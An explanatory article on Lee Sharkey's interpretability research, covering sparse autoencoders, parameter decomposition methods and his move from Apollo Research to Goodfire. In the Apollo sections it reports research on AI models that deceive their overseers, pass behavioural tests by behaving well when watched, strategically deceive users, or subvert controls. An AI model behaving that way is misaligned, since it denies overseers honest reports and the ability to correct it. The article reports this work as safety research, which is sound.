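# Lee Sharkey: his interpretability research at Apollo Research and Goodfire, and his views on AI safety

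## Who is Lee Sharkey, and why did he move from Apollo Research to Goodfire?

Lee Sharkey is an AI safety researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the algorithms neural networks learn. He is a principal investigator at Goodfire, a startup that builds interpretability tools, and before that he co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception. He is known mainly for two lines of research. He helped introduce sparse autoencoders, small networks that break another network's internal signals into simpler pieces, as a tool for understanding language models. More recently, he and his colleagues have worked on parameter decomposition, which breaks up the network itself. Nearly all of this was team research, and he supervised some of the papers while others did the daily work.

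### The ideas behind the research

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Its parameters are the numbers it learns in training, mostly arranged in grids called weight matrices, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The network uses the same parameters to process a photograph of a cat and a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, but computes different activations for each. Sharkey argued in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast after he moved to Goodfire, that the parameters, together with the architecture connecting them, implement the learned algorithm, while the activations are in some sense "along for the ride". He granted that the two do not separate quite so cleanly. Most interpretability research has nevertheless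 started from activations, which are easy to collect and compare across many inputs.

A neuron, a single unit with a single activation, is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things rather than one recognisable thing. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features (properties of the input that it keeps track of) than it has neurons, by letting the features overlap.

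A tiny image network could use one neuron to record two features, "there is a cat" and "there is a car", if the neuron's activation can be positive or negative. The activation would be +1 for a cat, −1 for a car and 0 for neither, and a later layer could recover both features by treating positive and negative values differently. The scheme fails on a picture with both a cat and a car, because the two signals cancel to 0, the value for neither. But if cats and cars rarely appear together, the network makes few mistakes while storing two features in one neuron. The scheme is worthwhile when features are rare, and a large network has many features that are absent from most inputs.

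This sharing helps the network but makes it harder to understand. Researchers commonly test what part of a network does by ablation, which means removing or shrinking the part to see whether the output changes. If they set the shared neuron to zero, the network stops recognising cats. A researcher who ran the test only on pictures of cats would wrongly conclude that the neuron was dedicated to cats. Sharkey has spent much of his career looking for better units than the neuron for describing networks.

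### From Conjecture to Apollo

His earlier research included work on goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning, where an agent trained by reward keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. He then became a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI safety company, where he worked on sparse autoencoders as a solution to superposition, according to his profile (*Lee Sharkey*) at MATS, a research programme where he mentors. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research with Marius Hobbhahn and others and became its chief strategy officer. The founding announcement is dated 29 May on Apollo's website (Apollo Research, 2023) and appeared the next day on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

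The founders worried most about a model that appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't, and hides this from the people overseeing it. They called detecting this kind of deception in real systems the biggest and most tractable step towards dealing with the problem, and they wanted to serve as an outside auditor for the companies building the most advanced models. They planned to build behavioural evaluations by breaking deception down into its components and prerequisites, then testing models for each. They also planned to do interpretability research, starting with a new method of their own and an existing approach to superposition.

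Behavioural tests can miss deception because a model that is good enough at it could behave well whenever someone is testing. Apollo's founders expected sufficiently capable models to get past every behavioural evaluation, so auditors would eventually need to examine the models' internals. But they thought that interpretability in 2023 was not yet good enough to use on the strongest models. They therefore kept Apollo's two arms separate and planned to combine them once the tools had matured. Apollo restated this goal in a hiring post later that year, saying that examining a model's internals alongside its behaviour should give stronger assurance than examining behaviour alone.

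The same post is the most exact record of who did what. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, and Dan Braun, the lead engineer, spearheaded the interpretability work "with guidance and advice from Lee Sharkey". Two years later, Sharkey called the interpretability group "my team" when talking to The Cognitive Revolution. The two descriptions are compatible, because Apollo Research also used the phrase "guidance and advice" for the role that Hobbhahn, its chief executive, had with the evaluations team. Sharkey was one of three people in the leadership, with Hobbhahn and the chief operating officer, Chris Akin. So he was the senior person responsible for interpretability, but he shouldn't be credited with running each project.

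In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) listed a research agenda called Sparsify under Sharkey's name alone. It also credited him with supervising several papers by scholars in the MATS programme, including an influential 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham and colleagues. Braun and Bushnaq were lead authors on the interpretability team's own papers.

According to the review, the interpretability team had tried to develop a new framework and an accompanying technique from scratch in about nine months. The technique, the Local Interaction Basis, gave mostly negative results, and the team concluded that it had moved to large models before it was sure the method worked on toy ones. Apollo also kept its interpretability research private for the first six months because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable AI. It later found that the lack of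 outside feedback had hurt the work more than it expected.

The evaluations arm had produced more results. It had built a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in which a language model strategically deceived its users under pressure. The UK's AI Safety Institute had contracted Apollo to develop deception evaluations, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service for weaknesses before OpenAI released it.

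### The move to Goodfire

Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that he moved after Apollo decided it would do better to "double down on the evals side of things", which left his team "a bit in the lurch". He said that everyone agreed with the decision, praised the organisation, and said he was still somewhat involved there. Apollo's first-year record may help explain the decision, since there was outside demand for evaluations and the interpretability programme needed more time, but Sharkey did not give these reasons himself.

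Sharkey already knew two of Goodfire's co-founders, Eric Ho and Tom McGrath. By his rough recollection, he had introduced them to each other about six months before he decided to move, and they went on to start the company. He called himself a "B character" in its founding story. According to Apollo Research, McGrath was also one of its three official advisers in April 2024. Braun and Bushnaq moved with Sharkey, so the people who had led Apollo's interpretability work day to day continued it at Goodfire.

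Sharkey moved from Apollo to Goodfire in the first half of 2025, most likely between his team's first two papers on parameter decomposition. His forum profile dates the first paper, published under Apollo's name, to 25 January and the second, published under Goodfire's, to 27 June.

Money probably mattered too. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that Goodfire's $50 million fundraise must have added to the appeal, since the research needs a lot of computing power and Apollo depended on philanthropy. Sharkey fully agreed. In 2024, Apollo had raised money from seven philanthropic sources and had two commercial contracts, and it complained that fundraising took up a significant part of its leaders' time. It could not match the salaries candidates expected or make offers quickly enough, and some candidates took jobs in industry instead.

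When Apollo started, its founders named interpretability tools among the things they might sell if donations fell short. They were wary of the idea because having to maximise profit may pull a company's incentives away from safety, and they said philanthropic or public money would ideally cover everything. Goodfire, where the team ended up, was commercial from the start. It is hard to judge from outside whether that has skewed its research, though the team's papers before and after the move pursue the same question.

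The two organisations also have different goals. Apollo studies whether a model would deceive its developers and whether anyone would notice, while Goodfire studies how a model produces its behaviour, so that people can predict and change it. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that releases fully open language models, described a typical Goodfire project. Goodfire used Ai2's models and training data to predict how a round of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes meant to preserve the wider gains in capability.

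### Apollo and Goodfire in late 2026

Both organisations now work inside OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named them among the company's first four "embedded" assessors, along with the evaluation groups METR and Transluce. Apollo had been pressing for this kind of arrangement. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that testing only the finished model shortly before release comes too late. It gave the example of an attack that OpenAI's systems made on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, much earlier in development.

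Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions they will examine: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The project closely resembles the audit that Apollo's founders planned in 2023.

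Goodfire's researchers will instead use the company's platform to analyse model internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarked that this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, given OpenAI's description. The work may be useful, but helping with debugging is not the same as independently assessing safety.

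Apollo's task is closer to an independent audit, and the dispute there is over access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Several researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

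Apollo did win some protection for its findings. Under the terms Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Still, Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. By that standard this is a first step, as the word "towards" in its title indicates.

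OpenAI held talks about buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times as OpenAI's staff tried to work out how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, was already one of Goodfire's backers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire. Cammarata had argued in October that neural networks are more legible than most of the field believes. According to Mowshowitz's account of the reporting, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

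Sharkey is still a principal investigator at Goodfire in London, and he mentors a London group in MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers. He does not assign topics, because he thinks people do good research only on questions they care about, but he wants every project to draw at least on the ideas behind parameter decomposition. He spent years helping to develop sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. On his MATS page, he tells applicants that most work on reverse engineering networks has relied on these methods and that they have "various issues".

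## What did his work on sparse autoencoders find, and why did he come to doubt them?

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition. If a network's features overlap, each activation vector (one layer's activations written as a list) should be a sum of a few feature directions from a much larger set. The autoencoder is trained to find that set from the activations alone.

It works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list of latents, c, and sets any latent that would come out negative to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder multiplies the directions of the active latents by their values and adds up the results. Training minimises

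L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the latents, and α sets how much it counts. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty for free by pairing tiny latents with very long directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the activation vector is (3, 4). The dictionary contains three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first latent to 3 and the second to 4 rebuilds the vector exactly, and so does setting the third latent to 5 and leaving the others at zero. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. If the network uses (0.6, 0.8) to represent a feature, the autoencoder has found a feature that no individual neuron shows. But training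 would also favour the single latent if the network used the first two directions as separate features that happened to occur together.

### From toy data to language models

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from Conjecture, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They chose 512 random feature directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained the autoencoder on the data points alone.

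To score the autoencoder, they matched each true direction with the most similar learned one and averaged the similarities. The autoencoder recovered nearly all the true features over almost a tenfold range of α, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. This surprised them slightly, because an autoencoder can rebuild its input well from the wrong directions, and theirs did so when the penalty was too low. An outside replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), got the same result.

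The test on a real language model, with six layers and 31 million parameters, was inconclusive. The team had no true features to compare against, so they looked for signs that had accompanied success on the toy data: some latents become permanently inactive once a dictionary has more entries than it needs, and dictionaries of different sizes learn similar features. In the language model, no latents became permanently inactive even in the largest dictionaries, and the dictionaries often learned different features.

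The team took the lack of silent latents as very weak evidence that more than 100,000 features shared a 256-dimensional space. Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because he thought many people read too much into it despite the caveats. He strongly suspected the autoencoders needed more training. In early 2023 the same three researchers tried a much smaller language model, and its results looked more like those from the toy data. Their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, describe a random sample of 31 latents. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to commas after numbers. But the researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded to both equations and words about the brain.

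The stronger evidence came from a project Sharkey supervised, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The team trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They mostly studied the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. To measure interpretability at scale, they had GPT-4 describe what a latent responded to and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. They scored each latent by the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

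By this measure, the latents in the early layers clearly beat individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Not all latents scored highly, and the first five in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

A causal test gave more persuasive evidence, showing that the latents affected what the model wrote on at least one task. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the earlier text makes "Bob" the right answer. The researchers ran the model on a version with a different name, copied latent values from that run into the original one, and counted how many they had to copy before the output changed to match. They needed fewer and smaller edits than with principal component analysis, a standard decomposition method.

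The dictionaries also missed a lot of the information in the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. They also found that accuracy fell smoothly as they raised α, with no kink to mark the right level of sparsity. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, a point that bears on Sharkey's later doubts.

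Within weeks, Anthropic published a bigger study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. It used 8 billion data points, compared with about 10 million for Cunningham's team, and found that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret.

It is a little unclear how much credit Sharkey deserves for this. A member of Cunningham's team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that both groups had followed the Conjecture report, but did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues called their approach similar to Sharkey's and described the interim reports as independent work prompted by Anthropic's earlier research on superposition. Sparse coding itself was decades old and came from neuroscience. Sharkey himself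 estimated that the report had brought progress forward by between 0.1 and 4 months, which seems about right for a useful idea that other people were close to.

### The faults

In the same retrospective, a comment under Conjecture's report, Sharkey predicted that sparse autoencoders would stay central to the field but listed three problems with them. The latents were probably too fine-grained and might not match the distinctions the network uses. The method did not show how latents interact. The sparsity penalty should also make the latents' values systematically too low.

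The last fault appears in the example above, where the best value for the third latent is 4.95, not 5, because lowering it by 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error and saves 0.005 in penalty. In general, a latent falls short by α/2 whatever its size, so weak features lose the largest share of their value and the weakest disappear. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, found this effect in Pythia-70M, where the rebuilt vectors averaged less than 90% of their original length in every layer but the last.

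Wright, working under Sharkey's supervision at MATS, retrained the decoders without the penalty and closed about 24% of the gap in perplexity. The results did not fully fit the theory, which predicted that a feature's frequency would make no difference, because frequency correlated strongly with how much the retraining rescaled each latent. Still, the problem caused by the penalty looked fixable. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) separated choosing which latents to use from estimating their size, and applied the penalty only to the choice. It reported that this solved the problem in typical settings, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

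The mismatch between what the autoencoder learns and what the network uses was harder to fix. The standard training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, including patterns that make no difference to the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead fed the reconstruction through the rest of the network and trained the autoencoder to preserve the network's final predictions. Sharkey came up with the idea and designed most of the experiments, while Braun led the analysis.

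They compared three autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model whose original prediction loss was 3.139. All three did similar damage to its predictions:

| What training preserves | Latents active per token | Latents in use overall | Added prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The network's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

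The standard autoencoder needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the one trained only on predictions. Braun and colleagues concluded that standard training captures structure in the dataset that matters little to the network's algorithm. But when autoencoders were trained only on predictions, two runs with different random starting points learned quite different latents. The reconstructed activations also led to different activations in the later layers than the originals did, so an autoencoder can evidently preserve the network's outputs without showing how the network computed them. Training the autoencoder to match the later layers as well mostly fixed this, though both new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

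Later work made the worry about datasets more serious. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality scores for autoencoders trained on real language models and on models with random parameters. A random model has learned no algorithm, so a good score on those measures can't be evidence that an autoencoder has found one.

Researchers also had to decide how large a dictionary should be. Many hoped that a big enough autoencoder would find a complete list of features that could not be broken down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested both whether the list was complete and whether its features could be broken down. Sharkey was one of the eight authors, and the research came out of the MATS groups that he and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher,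 supervised.

They first inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, using eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Some insertions made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there. Others improved it, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing something, and the obvious remedy is a larger one.

But larger dictionaries also merge separate features into single latents. Suppose a network has six features, three for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine can have one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty even though it doesn't match the network's six features. To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder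 on the first one's directions. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other parts.

They advised researchers to try several autoencoder sizes and choose whichever suited the task. Their result removes the main reason for thinking that an autoencoder's latents are the network's true units. It doesn't identify those units, since the network might still use a direction as a whole even if that direction splits neatly into parts.

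Even a latent with an obvious meaning can be misleading. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to general features as dictionaries grow. A "math" latent may split into "algebra" and "geometry" latents. They also found general latents that failed to fire where they should, because a more specific latent had absorbed part of their function. A "math" latent might not fire on a page of algebra, since activating both latents would increase the sparsity penalty. Anyone using the "math" latent to monitor a model would miss that page.

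Sharkey put these findings together in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), where he argued that the field's current approach had entered a crisis. He also had more basic complaints. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, and he had come to think that many of the field's other confusions followed from this. Some features seem to need several dimensions, and researchers had no general way to tell where one such feature ends and the next begins. A dictionary of separate directions also doesn't explain the geometry of features, such as why GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a circle.

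In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and Sharkey called their work "the straw that broke the camel's back". *Feature Hedging* (2025) also described sparse autoencoders as consistently worse than supervised baselines, which are methods trained on labelled examples of whatever the researcher wants to detect. Sharkey nevertheless called the results on practical tasks mixed and said there was still real progress to be made with the method.

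### Do sparse autoencoders give a shorter description?

Sharkey took splitting, merging and absorption as signs that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise. He preferred minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation is the one that takes the least information to state accurately. At first sight, sparse autoencoders do badly by this standard, because they replace a few hundred neurons or dimensions with tens of thousands of latents, and the network then predicts text less well.

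Whether an autoencoder shortens the description depends on what is being described. Sharkey wants to describe how a network functions over its whole training dataset, so the description's length includes what must be said about each input. For the standard autoencoder in Braun's comparison, writing down the layer's activations for one token takes 768 numbers, while the autoencoder needs about 69 latents, each with a label and a value. The dictionary adds roughly 20 million numbers, but it has to be stated only once, and the training text ran to about 400 million tokens, so the autoencoder's description is shorter over the whole dataset.

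I don't think this fully rescues the method, though.

The reconstruction is inaccurate, and recovering the lost accuracy would take extra information. It also describes the activations at only one layer and leaves out how the network computes the next layer from them, which is what reverse engineering is supposed to explain. Sparsity alone also doesn't limit the size of the dictionary. Braun and colleagues pointed out that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own entry. That would be as sparse as possible and would explain nothing, whereas a description-length standard would penalize every entry. Sharkey noted that Ayonrinde and colleagues had already applied such a standard to autoencoders in 2024, so his complaint is mainly about the usual training objective.

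### Were the neurons legible all along?

In 2026 Cammarata, also at Goodfire, raised a more radical objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Sharkey doubted sparse autoencoders as a tool, but Cammarata argued that the field had misunderstood the problem they were meant to solve. He thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in the early image models that convinced researchers of it, and that people can study most neurons directly.

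Part of Cammarata's evidence is a retraction of his own earlier interpretation. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and it became the original example of superposition. He now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

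He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% have two related functions. He stresses that these figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one function. He argues that many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses developed from a single idea. One neuron first detected "iy", later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

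A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer measurements. The researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a newer Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents describe each neuron they studied. Using the descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. More impressively, the descriptions let a model simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Curt Tigges, the first author, had also worked with Sharkey on the "Einstein" paper.

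This is consistent with the 2023 finding that latents were easier to interpret than the alternatives. Cunningham's team used weaker tools to write the descriptions and mostly compared directions in the residual stream of much smaller models, where there was little reason to expect individual dimensions to mean anything.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed the work but asked which texts it covered. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, so explanations need to hold up on unusual inputs. The writer suggested testing them on gibberish, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This seems the right challenge, because a description that works on ordinary text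 could fail in the cases that matter for safety.

Cammarata's view challenges Sharkey's early work more than his current position. Both now want to explain the network's own mechanisms instead of a substitute trained to imitate its activations, but they differ over where to look for those mechanisms. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey argued that a single mechanism can span several layers or attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. If he is right, even a fully understandable neuron may be only part of a mechanism, which is why he turned to decomposing the network's parameters.

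## How does parameter decomposition work, and what has it shown?

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers. It then looks for a set of lists of the same length, called components, that add up to the original (faithfulness). Countless sets would do this, so the researchers also want the network to need as few components as possible on any one input (minimality) and each component to involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component, which would be faithful and minimal but explain nothing.

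For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a two-by-two matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it turns (x, y) into (x, 2y). This matrix is the sum of two parts, one containing only the 1 and the other only the 2. Each part is rank-one, meaning that it outputs a fixed vector scaled by the input's component in one direction. On the input (1, 0), the part with the 1 gives the correct output by itself, so removing or halving the other part wouldn't change the output.

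The best split depends on the data. If every input were a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the layer would need both of those parts every time. The same matrix is also the sum of two other parts. One maps (1, 1) to (1, 2) and (1, −1) to zero, and the other maps (1, −1) to (1, −2) and (1, 1) to zero. With this split, each input again needs only one part.

The method therefore doesn't assume that neurons, attention heads or layers are the right units. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Sharkey told Daniel Filan that if a network does favour its individual neurons, the method should show this. So it could in principle support Cammarata's view.

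### The first method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Sharkey told Filan that APD grew out of his own dissatisfaction with sparse autoencoders and Bushnaq's ideas about a foundation for decomposing networks. According to the paper's contribution statement, Sharkey had the idea of splitting the parameters into sparsely used directions and first suggested how to train for each of the three properties. Bushnaq, with input from Jake Mendel, developed a better way to train for minimality, and Braun ran most of the experiments.

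The paper also proposed defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey thought the field lacked a definition of the term. Under this one, "cat" could be a feature but "cat or car" probably couldn't, because a component that detected both would need the machinery for both, and the network would use it more often than a component for either one alone.

For each input, APD runs the network and calculates gradients, which show how much the output would change if each parameter changed slightly. It uses these gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the k components with the highest estimated contributions, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. Training also pushes the components to sum to the original parameters and to have low rank, meaning that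 each component reads from and writes to few independent directions.

The team tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compressed five features into two dimensions, and each feature used its own column of the weight matrix. APD found a component for each column. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but were about 11% too short, similar to the shrinkage seen in sparse autoencoder latents. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition could not have found all five, because they split a matrix of this size into at most two parts.

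In a harder case, a network used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input feature. APD found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if the components needed to process the input remained, but otherwise the error rose sharply. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, APD still found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

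It is less clear whether this network was computing in superposition. Networks that do so are thought to manage with fewer neurons than functions because they need only a few of the functions at once. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network relied on this less than expected but couldn't confirm it, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead. Sharkey told Filan that follow-up experiments by Stefan Heimersheim, one of the paper's lead authors, had so far been inconclusive. The test still shows that APD can separate overlapping calculations in a trained network, but it may not show that APD can handle computation in superposition.

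Filan's more basic objection was that the experiments were about representations more than mechanisms. In both tests, APD had to recover one item per input feature, which is close to what sparse autoencoders are already designed to do. A real network might need five mechanisms to represent one feature, or have mechanisms that don't represent any individual feature.

Sharkey said this worry was reasonable and that he shared it. The team had started with cases where the two coincide because that made it easier to build networks with known answers. He suggested adding a rotation to the middle of the first toy network. Every input would use the whole rotation, so APD should find a single component for it, alongside the components for individual features.

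### Why every combination matters

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey ran a closely related test, with an identity matrix (which passes its input through unchanged) in place of the rotation. APD struggled with it, while their new method, SPD, succeeded fairly easily. This partly answers Filan, though the network was still a toy model.

SPD was meant to fix three faults in APD. Each APD component is as large as the entire network, so a decomposition with a thousand components takes a thousand times the memory. APD also worked only within a narrow range of settings, including the number k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Finally, APD used gradients to estimate what each component does. These estimates are often poor because gradients describe the effect of a tiny change, while removing a component is a large change.

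To save memory, SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but each rank-one subcomponent takes only 3,840 numbers to store (768 for one direction and 3,072 for the other). SPD can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can still handle superposition. But it splits mechanisms that have a higher rank or span several layers into pieces, which researchers then have to group.

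SPD replaces the gradient scores and k with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 that small auxiliary networks learn to predict for each subcomponent on each input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore always lies between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, one with 0.3 can shrink to 30%, and one with 0 can disappear. Training requires the masked network to reproduce the original output, and it also penalises high importance. The penalty pushes every g down, and errors in the output push it back up where the network needs the subcomponent.

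A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once and checks that the output stays the same can miss some that matter. If a decomposition contains a piece M and its opposite, −M, removing both changes nothing, so they would pass as unimportant even though removing only one would change the output.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a decomposition could also memorise the training data. It could have one component for each training input, built to give the right output on that input, plus a leftover component so that they all sum to the network's parameters. If only the matching component were used each time, the decomposition would reproduce every output perfectly while revealing nothing about the network. Masks that restore some of the other components would expose this by ruining the output.

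Random masks sample these combinations but can easily miss the worst ones. When the team trained a decomposition of a language model with random masks alone, they could find permitted masks that made the model's predictions worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an optimiser that searches for the values of r that do the most damage. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances so that those masks do less damage.

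The test would be too strict if the adversary could choose the values of r freely, though. Mechanisms that a network isn't using still add noise to its calculations, which normally stays small because the positive and negative parts mostly cancel. An adversary could change the output by removing only the negative parts, even if the decomposition were good. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same values of r across a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults.

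VPD also penalises subcomponents that the network uses often. The penalty for one subcomponent used on half of all inputs is larger than the combined penalty for two used on a quarter each, which favours splitting unrelated jobs into separate subcomponents. Sharkey had noticed that some subcomponents did two jobs, which helped motivate the penalty. Bushnaq designed the penalty and the adversarial test, while Sharkey managed the project and analysed the model's attention layers.

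### Taking a language model apart

The team published VPD in May 2026 with its first full decomposition of a language model, a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they trained themselves. They split the model's 24 weight matrices other than those that convert tokens to activations and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents they provided, and on average 205 of these mattered at any one token.

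How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on which ones are switched on:

| What is switched on | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows what percentage of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally badly. The percentages fall quickly because most of a model's improvement comes early in training. By this standard, the 205 or so subcomponents that are supposed to matter perform only as well as a much less trained model, though this is still respectable for this kind of method. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an earlier sparse autoencoder recovered about 10% after replacing just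 one layer of GPT-4, although the models differ too much for an exact comparison.

The adversarial results are more worrying. The researchers measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's, where 0 means no difference. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160. So masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can severely disrupt the model's predictions, and a moderately long search finds these combinations.

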